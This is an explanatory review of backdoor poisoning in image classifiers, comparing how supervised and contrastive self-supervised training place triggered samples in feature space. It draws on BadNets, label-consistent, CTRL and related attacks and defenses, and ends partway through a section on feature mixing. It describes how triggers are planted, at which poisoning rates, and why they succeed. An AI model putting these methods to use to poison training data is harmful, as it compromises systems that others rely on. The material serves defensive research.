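# How supervised and self-supervised training place backdoor-triggered samples in feature space

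## Backdoor poisoning and the two ways of learning features

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose in advance when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to a small share of the training samples. The model then learns the backdoor during ordinary training.

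An image classifier turns each image into a long list of numbers before assigning it a class. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in feature space, where images that the network treats similarly lie close together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, found that when a network is trained on poisoned images with their labels, the images containing the trigger form their own cluster, but when it is trained on the same images without labels, they lie among images of the same subject. Other researchers, studying attacks designed for unlabeled data, have found them mixed in with the attacker's target class. The disagreement matters because some backdoor defenses learn features without labels and use the labels only later.

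### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The simplest attack that Huang and colleagues ran uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. The attacker picks 5 percent of the training images at random, adds a two-by-two-pixel square to each, and changes their labels to a single target class. If the target class is "cat", a photograph of a truck with the square is labeled a cat. Someone unaware of the attack then trains a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the whole set. The trained network put every test image with the square into the target class. It still classified 94.9 percent of unaltered test images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the attack.

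Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the method in *BadNets* and tested it on handwritten digits and American traffic signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored network classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0 to 89.3 percent. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. Their attacker ran the whole training process for the victim, but in much later work, including that of Huang and colleagues, the attacker has access only to the data.

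Both examples are poisoned-label attacks, in which the attacker takes images from other classes (their source classes) and relabels them as the target class. A person who looks at a truck labeled "cat" will notice the error. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that inspecting a small part of the training set can reveal such an attack. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each fitted its label. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the worst 300.

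A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays true. Only adding the trigger to some cat images mostly fails against a network that learns from labels, because the network can recognize the cat without relying on the trigger. Turner and colleagues found that even at a poisoning rate of 25 percent, attack success exceeded 50 percent for only one class. They then made the cat slightly harder to recognize before adding the trigger, either with small pixel changes computed to mislead another classifier or by using an image generator to blend the picture a little toward a different class. When Huang and colleagues used the pixel-change version on a quarter of the target-class images, the attack succeeded more than 99 percent of the time.

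### Two measures of success

Write $h$ for the trained model, $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for the true class of $x$ and $y_t$ for the target class. The attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\,h(T(x)) = y_t \;\middle|\; y \neq y_t\,\right],$$

the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is $\Pr[h(x) = y]$ over unaltered test inputs. The condition $y \neq y_t$ keeps real cats out of the count. If they stayed in, a perfect ten-class model with no backdoor at all would score about 10 percent.

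Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be read together. A broken model that answers "cat" to everything has an attack success rate of 100 percent when "cat" is the target class, and only its clean accuracy of 10 percent shows that it is broken. Some papers report a count instead of a rate. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, by Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, counts the validation images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. With 100 classes of 50 validation images each, the maximum is 4,950, so a count of 2,475 corresponds to an attack success rate of 50 percent.

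Neither number shows where triggered samples lie in feature space. A model can classify a triggered truck image as a cat even when its features are far from those of real cats. Explaining how this happens requires examining the parts of the network separately.

### Encoder, classifier head and what each loss pulls together

A classifier $h(x) = g(f(x))$ consists of an encoder $f$, which turns an image into a feature vector, and a classifier head $g$, often a single layer, which turns that vector into a class. A single-layer head divides feature space into one region per class, with flat boundaries between regions. Two clusters that are far apart can lie in the same region and be assigned the same class.

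In end-to-end supervised training, both parts learn at once from labeled images. The usual loss, the quantity that training drives down, is cross-entropy. For a head with one weight vector $w_k$ per class (leaving out a constant term), it is

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(x, y) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(w_y^\top f(x)\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(w_k^\top f(x)\right)}.$$

Lowering the loss pulls an image's feature vector toward the weight vector of its label and pushes it away from the weight vectors of the other classes. For a poisoned sample, $y$ is the label it carries after the attack. The loss has no term that compares one image with another. Images with the same label tend to come together because they all move toward the same $w_y$, but the loss can be very low even if they don't. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023)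 point out that poisoned samples therefore need not lie near the clean target-class images that share their label.

Self-supervised training dispenses with labels and makes a training signal out of the images themselves. The best-known contrastive version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each by random augmentation: cropping and resizing, distorting the colors, blurring. Every view passes through the encoder and then through a small extra network, the projection head, which gives a vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss, NT-Xent, is

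$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\right)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and the sum runs over the other $2N - 1$ views in the batch. Lowering it pulls the two views of one image together and pushes both away from the views of every other image. In the SimCLR runs behind the plots of Huang and colleagues, with 512 images to a batch, that means one partner to approach and 1,022 views to avoid.

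After training, researchers discard the projection head and keep the encoder. The feature space they inspect is therefore the encoder's output, one step before the space where the loss pulls samples together or pushes them apart.

The two formulas look alike because, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes it, the contrastive loss (also called InfoNCE) is a cross-entropy in which the correct answer is the matching view instead of a class. So the two kinds of training differ less in the form of the loss than in where the correct answer comes from.

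The NT-Xent loss doesn't use class labels, so it pushes images of two different cats apart just as it does a cat and a truck. The learned features still group images by what they show. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen SimCLR features and reached 76.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, matching a supervised ResNet-50. This is probably because the subject of a picture is most of what survives cropping and recoloring. But any other feature that survives can reduce the loss equally well. Chen and colleagues noticed that different crops of one photograph share a color distribution, which is enough to match them without regard to the subject, so they considered color distortion essential. A trigger that survives the augmentations could act as a similar shortcut.

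MoCo and BYOL also recur in this literature. MoCo works much like SimCLR but compares each view with a running store of features that a slowly changing copy of the encoder produced from earlier batches. In BYOL, one network learns to predict the features that a slowly changing copy of itself gives to the other view. Li and colleagues group BYOL with the contrastive methods, although strictly it only pulls views of the same image together and does not push different images apart.

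### False labels and altered unlabeled images

The term "backdoor attack" covers two situations that differ in what the attacker has available, and results from one do not automatically apply to the other.

In one situation, the victim trains on labeled data and the attacker relies on false labels. Only the false label links the square on a picture of a truck to the class "cat". Huang and colleagues designed their defense for attackers who tamper with a labeled training set but cannot change the network or the loss. They tested it mainly on poisoned-label attacks, and on one clean-label attack.

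In the self-supervised setting, the victim trains an encoder on unlabeled images they have collected, then fits a classifier head on labeled data that may be entirely clean. False labels therefore don't help the attacker. In the attack by Saha and colleagues, the attacker pastes the trigger at a random spot on pictures of the target class, such as Rottweilers, and leaves them on the web for data-collection scripts to pick up. The encoder has to learn to associate the trigger with the dog in the same picture. Inspection offers little protection when datasets are very large. Saha and colleagues cite an encoder trained on a billion public Instagram images, and they are sure nobody had looked through them.

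Clean-label attacks on labeled data and attacks on unlabeled data can look much the same on disk, as a folder of target-class images with a pattern added, but they are designed differently. Turner and colleagues make the subject of each image harder to recognize so that a supervised network will rely on the trigger. An attacker who expects contrastive training needs the subject to remain recognizable so that the network associates it with the trigger. An experiment in which self-supervised training defeats an attack like Turner's is therefore almost no evidence that it would resist an attack designed for unlabeled data. Huang and colleagues excluded attacks of the second kind on the grounds that they need control of other parts of training, such as the loss, but the attack by Saha and colleagues alters only the images.

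### Poisoned training samples and triggered test inputs

A feature-space plot can show either poisoned training samples or test images with the trigger added. A large network can memorize individual training samples, so the positions of the poisoned ones may exaggerate the trigger's effect on a new image. Triggered test images had no influence on the encoder, and the attack success rate is measured only on them. A plot and a success rate in the same paper may therefore be based on different images.

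In a clean-label attack, the conclusion can depend on which triggered images are examined. A poisoned training image labeled "cat" does show a cat, so if it lies among the clean cats in feature space, the cause could be semantic grouping or entanglement, an overlap between triggered images and the target class that the trigger itself causes. A test image of a truck with the trigger added can help distinguish the two, because it would lie with the trucks under semantic grouping and with the cats under entanglement, though it could also lie somewhere else.

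Huang and colleagues plot training samples. The plots are informative for the poisoned-label attack, because the poisoned images come from many classes and could have landed near any of them. But in the clean-label attack, the poisoned images' true class is the target class, so the finding that they lie near their true class after self-supervised training also means that they lie near the target class. The panels also differ in density, because they all show 10 percent of the clean samples, but those for supervised training show all the poisoned samples and those for self-supervised training show only 30 percent of them.

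### What a t-SNE or UMAP picture can show

Feature vectors have hundreds of coordinates, so researchers flatten them to two dimensions for display, nearly always with t-SNE or UMAP. For each point $x_i$, t-SNE first works out how strongly every other point counts as a neighbor:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

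t-SNE tunes the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbors, a setting called perplexity. It then moves the points on the page until their neighbor relations match those in the original feature space as closely as possible. UMAP connects each point to its nearest neighbors in a graph and lays out the graph. Both methods aim to preserve which points are neighbors.

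A wide gap between clusters in a t-SNE picture does not imply a wide gap in feature space. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in the formula above leaves the result unchanged, because the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) build on this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, and runs from −1 to 1. They prove that for any clustered dataset, there is another whose silhouette score is arbitrarily close to zero and whose possible t-SNE pictures are exactly the same. Earlier proofs established that well-separated clusters do show up as clusters. Preliminary experiments in the same paper suggest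 that UMAP has similar weaknesses.

*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) tested t-SNE in a setting close to that of the backdoor plots, using CIFAR-10 features from a trained image network. t-SNE placed images of ambiguous class deep inside well-separated clusters, and at low perplexity it also broke the data into small clusters that did not exist. A truck with a cat trigger is ambiguous by design, so a plot may well show it inside one class's cluster when its feature vector lies between the two classes.

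Researchers disagree somewhat about how well t-SNE and UMAP show small groups, which matters here because poisoned samples are few. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) judged both methods suitable for finding neighbors, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging distances between clusters, their density, or how separable two classes are. Bergam and colleagues dispute the part about outliers. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest, while principal component analysis, an older method that preserves overall distances better, kept most of them apart. Jeon and colleagues based their rating largely on a study of how well people spot outliers in such plots, which is good evidence about typical data but doesn't guarantee that a particular plot will show them. If a plot shows no trigger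 cluster, it seems safest to treat that as weak evidence that none exists in feature space.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring overlap in the original feature space, using what they call the entanglement ratio. They mix n images from each class with n triggered images, then take separate clean images of the target class and count what share of each one's nearest neighbors in the mix carry the trigger. With ten classes, chance alone would give a share of about one in eleven. A ratio well above that is evidence of real overlap, but if the triggered images also show the target class, their subject alone could explain the overlap.

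## The case that labels gather triggered samples into a cluster

Huang and colleagues attribute the trigger cluster mostly to end-to-end supervised training. They argue that a large network has enough spare capacity to learn the trigger as a feature, and that training the encoder on false labels draws together all the images that contain it. They support this by comparing supervised and self-supervised training on the same poisoned images.

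### The 2022 comparison

The experiment used two poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, both with "cat" as the target class. One used the BadNets attack, which adds a small square to images and falsely labels them as cats. The other used the label-consistent attack, the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues. In this experiment, that attack changed each chosen cat image by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255 before adding the square. The paper gives poisoning rates for its main experiments but not for this comparison.

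Huang and colleagues used labels to train a ResNet-18 on each version for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They then removed the labels and trained the same kind of network with SimCLR, using 1,000 epochs and stronger augmentation, so the two training setups differ in more than the labels. For each of the four networks, they used t-SNE to plot the output of the last residual unit, the final block of layers before the classifier head.

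After training with labels, the BadNets images formed their own cluster, although they showed animals and vehicles of every class. The label-consistent images, all of them cats, also formed their own cluster, apart from the clean cats. After training without labels, the BadNets images lay among other images of the same kind of animal or vehicle, and the label-consistent images lay among the clean cats.

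The two BadNets plots are the more informative pair, but they show only training images, so memorization may contribute to the clustering. The supervised experiment in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) helps here because it plots the features of test images, which the network had never seen. The researchers poisoned 1 percent of the training data, drawn from all classes, using a trigger that changes an image's frequency content instead of covering a patch. After 20 epochs, the attack success rate was 100 percent and clean accuracy was 83 percent. In the feature plot, the triggered test images again formed a cluster well apart from the clean target class.

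### How a false label favors the trigger over the subject

Suppose an attacker picks 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images at random, or 2,500 images, adds a square to each and labels them all "cat". About 250 of them already show cats, and about 250 come from each of the other nine classes. The training set now has about 4,750 ordinary trucks labeled "truck" and 250 trucks that have the square and are labeled "cat". A network that classifies by subject alone gets the 4,750 right and the 250 wrong, and the same happens with the other eight relabeled classes. The square is the only thing the 2,250 relabeled images share that predicts "cat", so the network can fit them all with a single feature that responds to the square, instead of memorizing each one.

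The cross-entropy loss shows how this changes the features. A training step pushes the feature vector of an image in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CE}}}{\partial f(x)} = w_y - \sum_{k} p_k w_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network currently gives to class $k$. If the network is almost certain that a triggered truck is a truck, the push is roughly $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{truck}}$. For a triggered frog it is roughly $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{frog}}$. Both images move toward the cat weight vector, and each moves away from the weight vector of its own subject. Meanwhile the thousands of clean trucks push the encoder to keep recognizing trucks. The encoder can lower the loss on both groups only by responding to the square. In a triggered truck, any feature that marks it as a truck raises the loss, and any feature that marks the square lowers it.

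This account fits the label-consistent attack less well, because those images are correctly labeled. In that attack, the attacker changes pixels to obscure the cat, which has part of the effect that false labels have in BadNets.

Li and colleagues found evidence that supervised networks learn the trigger quickly and ignore the image's subject. In their supervised runs, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, in some cases to nearly zero within a few epochs. A defense that sets aside the 1 percent of images with the lowest early loss caught 92.8 percent of the poisoned images and only 0.07 percent of the clean ones.

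They also estimated the mutual information between an image's features with and without the trigger, which measures how much information one gives about the other. As they strengthened the trigger, attack success rose to about 100 percent, while the mutual information quickly fell to its lowest level and stayed there. Clean accuracy hardly changed. So the network still used the subject in clean images but kept little information about it when the trigger was present. This is perhaps the most direct support for the mechanism. It is stronger evidence because these attacks altered only target-class images, whose subject would have predicted the label just as well as the trigger.

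### The margin argument

*Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, Karami and colleagues, 2022) quantifies how strongly a classifier must respond to the trigger. It uses a linear classifier, which gives an image $x$ the score $w_k \cdot x$ for class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score. The trigger is a fixed pattern $\Delta x$ added to the image. Let $s$ be the source class, $t$ the target class, and $\tau$ the margin by which the correct class's score must exceed every other score. This $\tau$ is unrelated to the constant in the contrastive loss.

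The triggered image carries the target label, so if the classifier fits it with margin $\tau$,

$$w_t \cdot (x + \Delta x) - w_s \cdot (x + \Delta x) \geq \tau.$$

If the classifier also assigns the clean version of the image to its true class with margin $\tau$,

$$w_s \cdot x - w_t \cdot x \geq \tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels every term that contains $x$ and leaves

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot \Delta x \geq 2\tau.$$

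If the margin is 1 and a clean truck scores 4 for "truck" and 3 for "cat", then "cat" must win by at least 1 once the square is added. The square might add 1.5 to the "cat" score and subtract 0.5 from the "truck" score, giving 4.5 against 3.5. This changes the difference between the scores by 2, twice the margin, because the square has to cancel the lead of 1 for "truck" and then create a lead of 1 for "cat".

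The square has to shift the scores further for trucks that are easy to recognize. If a clean truck scores 9 for "truck" and 3 for "cat", the square has to shift the difference by 7. $\Delta x$ changes a linear classifier's scores by the same amount whatever the rest of the image shows, so the square must be strong enough to change the prediction from "truck" to "cat" for even the clearest truck among the poisoned images.

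It also has to do this with very few pixels. A two-by-two square covers 12 of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image. If it changes each of them by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an effect of 2 requires the cat and truck weights on those 12 values to differ by a third on average. (A square that replaces pixels, as in BadNets, changes each image by a slightly different amount, but the inequality still holds image by image.)

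The derivation depends on an assumption about the clean versions of triggered images, which are usually absent from the training set because the attacker replaces them with the triggered ones. A backdoored network with 95 percent clean accuracy would probably classify most of these clean images correctly, though not always by the full margin. Wang and colleagues say only that the result "loosely suggests" a stronger tie between the trigger and the target class than between ordinary features and the true class. They also checked a deep network with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the decision. The map, made for a single test image, showed the network relying on the trigger and ignoring the rest of the picture.

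### Why a bound on scores is not yet a cluster

The linear classifier can satisfy the bound without gathering triggered samples into a cluster. Adding $\Delta x$ to every poisoned image shifts them all by the same amount in the same direction. This changes the scores and the backdoor works, but a triggered truck is still exactly as far from a triggered frog as the clean truck was from the clean frog.

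The same steps do yield something about deep networks if the encoder's features take the place of the raw pixels. For a network with a single-layer head that fits both versions of the image with margin $\tau$,

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot \left(f(T(x)) - f(x)\right) \geq 2\tau.$$

If $w_t - w_s$ has length 1 and the margin is 1, the triggered truck must lie at least 2 units from its clean original. But the inequality doesn't determine where on the cat side of the boundary it lands. It could be among the clean cats, in a distant cluster with the other triggered images, or somewhere else.

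Most directions in feature space also have no effect on the head's predictions. ResNet-18 features have 512 coordinates, and the differences between the head's ten weight vectors span at most nine directions. In the other 503 or more, a triggered truck could still resemble other trucks without affecting the loss. Whether it does in practice has to be measured on trained encoders.

### Measured distances in supervised networks

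*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) measured distances between average feature vectors in a supervised residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the images poisoned and "airplane" as the target class. The averages for the other nine classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the clean airplane average when their images were clean, and 1.1 to 1.8 units from it when the images carried the trigger. Within each class, the triggered images were also more tightly packed than the clean ones.

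These figures confirm that supervised training pulls triggered images out of their own classes and brings them together. They fit less well with the idea of a separate cluster. From the distances and spreads that Granziol reports, one can work out how far apart two randomly chosen images typically are, as a root-mean-square distance:

| Pair of images | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Clean airplane and clean image of another class | 5.9–6.9 |
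| Two clean airplanes | 3.1 |
| Clean airplane and triggered image from another class | 2.7–3.3 |
| Two triggered images from the same non-airplane class | 1.4–2.4 |

The triggered images form a compact group, but a clean airplane is about as close to them as to other airplanes, so the group might be better described as a dense patch inside or beside the target class. Adding the trigger to real airplanes still moved their average by 1.9 units, although their label had always been "airplane". The patch therefore has its own position, and the network still represents the trigger as distinct from the target class.

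*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) reports a silhouette score of 0.19 for BadNets under ordinary supervised training, which also suggests modest separation. A point with that score is, on average, 81 percent as far from the other points in its own group as from those in the nearest other group. The score rose to 0.32 with sharpness-aware training, which looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights do not raise the loss much. The degree of separation therefore depends on how the supervised training is done, even for the same attack.

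Li and colleagues found a clearer separation with their entanglement ratio. In supervised networks, the nearest neighbors of clean target-class images included triggered images about as rarely as images from any other non-target class. This doesn't necessarily contradict the distances from 2026, because the attacks were different and average distances don't determine which images are nearest neighbors. But it does show that being near the target class is different from being mixed in with it.

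Neural collapse gives a theoretical reason to expect triggered images to lie close to the target class. In this pattern, the features of each class tend to shrink toward the class average late in supervised training, when the network makes almost no errors on its training data. Granziol argues that the features of poisoned images should shrink toward the target-class average too, since those images carry the target label. If the collapse were complete, triggered images would not form a separate cluster. But *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) presents evidence that triggers weaken the collapse, which may be why triggered images end up close to the target class but still distinguishable from it.

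The kind of trigger may matter too. Wang and colleagues tested Activation Clustering, a defense that splits the features of a class into two groups and removes the suspicious one. It cut the attack success rate of BadNets from 98.4 to 3.2 percent, but left the rate at 100 percent for a faint checkerboard spread over the whole image. They think supervised training places images with such a pattern close to clean target-class images. But the frequency trigger in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* is also spread over the whole image, and it formed a separate cluster in the plot, so a trigger's extent alone can't explain the difference.

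### Why the pull disappears without labels

Without labels, the inequality that forced the triggered truck across the boundary no longer applies. A truck and its triggered copy differ in four of 1,024 pixels, and no label requires the encoder to treat them differently, so Wang and colleagues expect an encoder trained this way to give the two nearly the same features.

The trigger can itself serve as a shortcut for matching views, which makes that reasoning incomplete. With 5 percent of the images poisoned, a SimCLR batch of 512 contains about 26 triggered images, or 52 views. An encoder that recognized the square in all 52 could narrow the search for a triggered view's partner from 1,023 candidates to 51.

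However, the encoder must still use the rest of the picture to find the right partner among those 51. This is the main difference from supervised training, where evidence of the truck in a triggered truck image labeled "cat" raises the loss. Under the contrastive loss, the same evidence helps match the two views, so training favors keeping information about the subject even if the encoder also records the square.

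Wang and colleagues poisoned 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with BadNets, trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, and compared each image's label with the most common label among its 2,500 nearest neighbors in feature space. The two labels differed for 96.8 percent of the poisoned images but only 11 percent of the clean ones. They measured neighbors in the output of the projection head, whereas Huang and colleagues plotted the encoder's output.

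A high rate of disagreement proves little unless the network groups images well by class, as SimCLR did. When Wang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing its input, the labels disagreed for 94.7 percent of the poisoned images but also for 78 percent of the clean ones, because the autoencoder didn't group images well by class.

The SimCLR result also counts against a hidden trigger cluster. If the 1,000 poisoned images had formed a tight group, each would have had 999 neighbors with the target label. Another label could then have won the vote only if at least 1,000 of the remaining 1,501 neighbors had it. The winning label was probably always the true class, though the test doesn't establish this.

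Later work repeats the finding for poisoned-label attacks. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, plotted SimCLR features of CIFAR-10 with UMAP and found BadNets images still among their original classes. Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, also report that poisoned-label images remain close to the clean data. The two papers share two authors, so they are not fully independent. Both found that label-consistent images moved away from the clean data, unlike in the plot by Huang and colleagues. This suggests that the 2022 finding is less secure for clean-label attacks.

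Huang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on pictures or neighbor counts. They trained an encoder without labels, froze it, and then trained only the head on all the labels, including the false ones. If the encoder had recorded the trigger in a form that the head could easily use, the false labels should have been enough to create the backdoor. They also put a supervised encoder into their full defense in place of the self-supervised one. The attacks included Blended, which overlays a faint cartoon on the whole image, and WaNet, which slightly warps it. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

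| Training | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end supervised, no defense | 100 | 98.25 | 99.19 | 98.64 |
| Frozen self-supervised encoder, head trained on all labels | 5.20 | 12.19 | 5.87 | 9.48 |
| Full defense with a supervised encoder | 100 | 99.93 | 98.50 | 98.40 |

The head was trained on the same false labels as the end-to-end network, yet the backdoor almost vanished. With the frozen encoder, clean accuracy was about 82 percent. A model with that accuracy and no backdoor would put about 2 percent of the other classes' images into the target class if it spread its errors evenly. The measured rate was higher. The excess could come from a faint trace of the trigger in the features, or from the head, which was trained on more "cat" labels than any other kind and may have been biased toward that class.

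## The case that contrastive training ties the trigger to the target class

Li and colleagues argue that training without labels changes how a backdoor forms but does not prevent it. A supervised network can learn to classify triggered images as the target class wherever they lie in feature space. According to Li and colleagues, a contrastive encoder moves triggered images among those of the target class, so a head later fitted on correct labels still learns the backdoor. Their evidence comes from attacks that place the trigger only on images that really show the target class, whereas the BadNets attack that Huang and colleagues ran places it on images of every class.

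### The first attack on unlabeled images

Saha and colleagues made the first such attack, on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They pasted a small colored patch onto half the images in one class, about 650 images or 0.5 percent of the dataset, and trained encoders on the whole dataset without labels. They then froze each encoder and fitted a linear head on clean labeled images amounting to 1 percent of the dataset. The table shows how many of 4,950 triggered validation images from other classes the model classified as the target class, averaged over ten pairs of target class and trigger. MSF is a variant of BYOL that also pulls each image toward its nearest neighbors.

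| Training method | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% |

The attack success rate varied widely between target classes. With BYOL, it was 6 percent when the target class was "vacuum cleaner" and 74 percent when it was "gas mask". When Saha and colleagues fitted the head on 10 percent of the dataset, correctly labeled, instead of 1 percent, the average for BYOL rose to 38 percent.

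They also plotted the features of validation images from ten classes. With a clean MoCo encoder, the triggered images were spread over the whole plot, but with a backdoored one they lay close to the target class. The same group's plots for BYOL and MSF look similar. Memorization can't explain this closeness, because the images weren't in the training data. The content of the images can't explain it either, because most of them show other classes.

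Saha and colleagues think the encoder learns to detect the trigger because the patch looks nearly the same in both views of an image, which makes the views easy to match. The patch appears only with the target class, so the encoder associates it with that class. They compared this with a simpler explanation, that the link forms when a crop leaves the trigger in one view and removes it from the other. The simpler explanation is probably wrong, because the average count for MoCo fell from 461 to 52 when they forced the trigger to appear in only one view.

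The association also depends on which images carry the trigger. A clean MoCo encoder gave about 47 percent accuracy on triggered images. Accuracy fell to 31.8 percent when the trigger was added to all of the roughly 1,300 training images of one class, but only to 41.7 percent when it was added to about 6,500 training images picked at random from all classes. The random selection reduced accuracy less despite altering five times as many images, presumably because it didn't associate the trigger with any one class.

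The encoder seems to learn to link the trigger to a kind of subject. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, with "Rottweiler" as the target class, the five classes that attracted the most triggered images were all dog breeds. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* similarly reports that when an encoder's target class was "truck" and the labeled data for the head had no such class, triggered images tended to be classified as buses, pickup trucks and trains. If the backdoor worked through a label, there would be no reason for it to spread to similar classes.

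### How aligning two views could create the link

The same paper, whose first author is also Changjiang Li, introduced CTRL, an attack that replaces the patch with a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which random cropping is less likely to remove. With SimCLR training and 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, CTRL's attack success rate was 85.3 percent, compared with 33.2 percent for a randomly placed patch. On ImageNet-100, CTRL's rate was between 20 and 39 percent, depending on the training method.

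The paper explains the attack with a simple model. Let $x$ be an image of the target class, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the image with the trigger added. The encoder's output for $x_*$ is assumed to be a weighted mix of the features of the image and those of the trigger,

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r),$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. Feature vectors have length 1, so the product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. Write $x^+$, $r^+$ and $x_*^+$ for the same things in the second view. The similarity between the two views of a triggered image is then

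$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right].$$

The first term compares the image with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the last, a cross term, compares the image with the trigger. Contrastive training pushes their sum toward 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the first two terms contribute at most 0.25 each, so the cross term has to contribute the other 0.5 for the sum to reach 1. That requires $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ to point in the same direction, which puts the trigger in the same part of feature space as the target class.

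The paper turns this into a theorem with two assumptions. One is that training succeeds in aligning views, so that the similarity between the two views of a triggered image is at least $1-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. Since the first two terms can't exceed $(1-\alpha)^2$ and $\alpha^2$, the cross term must be at least $2\alpha(1-\alpha) - \epsilon$. Dividing by $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ gives

$$f(x)^\top f(r) \geq 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

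The other assumption is that the encoder spreads images widely enough for an image $\tilde{x}$ from another class to have, on average, no similarity to $x$. If $\tilde{x}$ is given the trigger, only its trigger part, with weight $\alpha$, then resembles the target class. Multiplying the bound above by $\alpha$ gives Theorem 5.1:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\right] \geq \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

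For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound takes these values:

| Trigger weight $\alpha$ | Lower bound on similarity to the target class |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 |

The bound peaks at $\alpha = 1 - \sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, where it equals $1 - \sqrt{2\epsilon}$. A similarity of 0.55 is an angle of about 56 degrees, whereas unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. Whether that is enough for the backdoor to work depends on how much of the original subject remains. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a triggered truck keeps 80 percent of its truck features, and a guaranteed similarity of 0.14 to cats would hardly outweigh them, but at $\alpha = 0.78$ it keeps only 22 percent.

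According to the paper, the theorem shows that entanglement first grows and then shrinks as the trigger gets stronger. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on similarity, and the true similarity could stay high while the bound falls. Experiments are therefore needed to show the rise and fall.

### Do features mix linearly?

The paper offers little support for the mixing model. It says the model holds approximately for some encoders and cites work on mixup, which trains networks on blended pairs of images. Mixup encourages a network to behave linearly between images, but SimCLR does not blend images.

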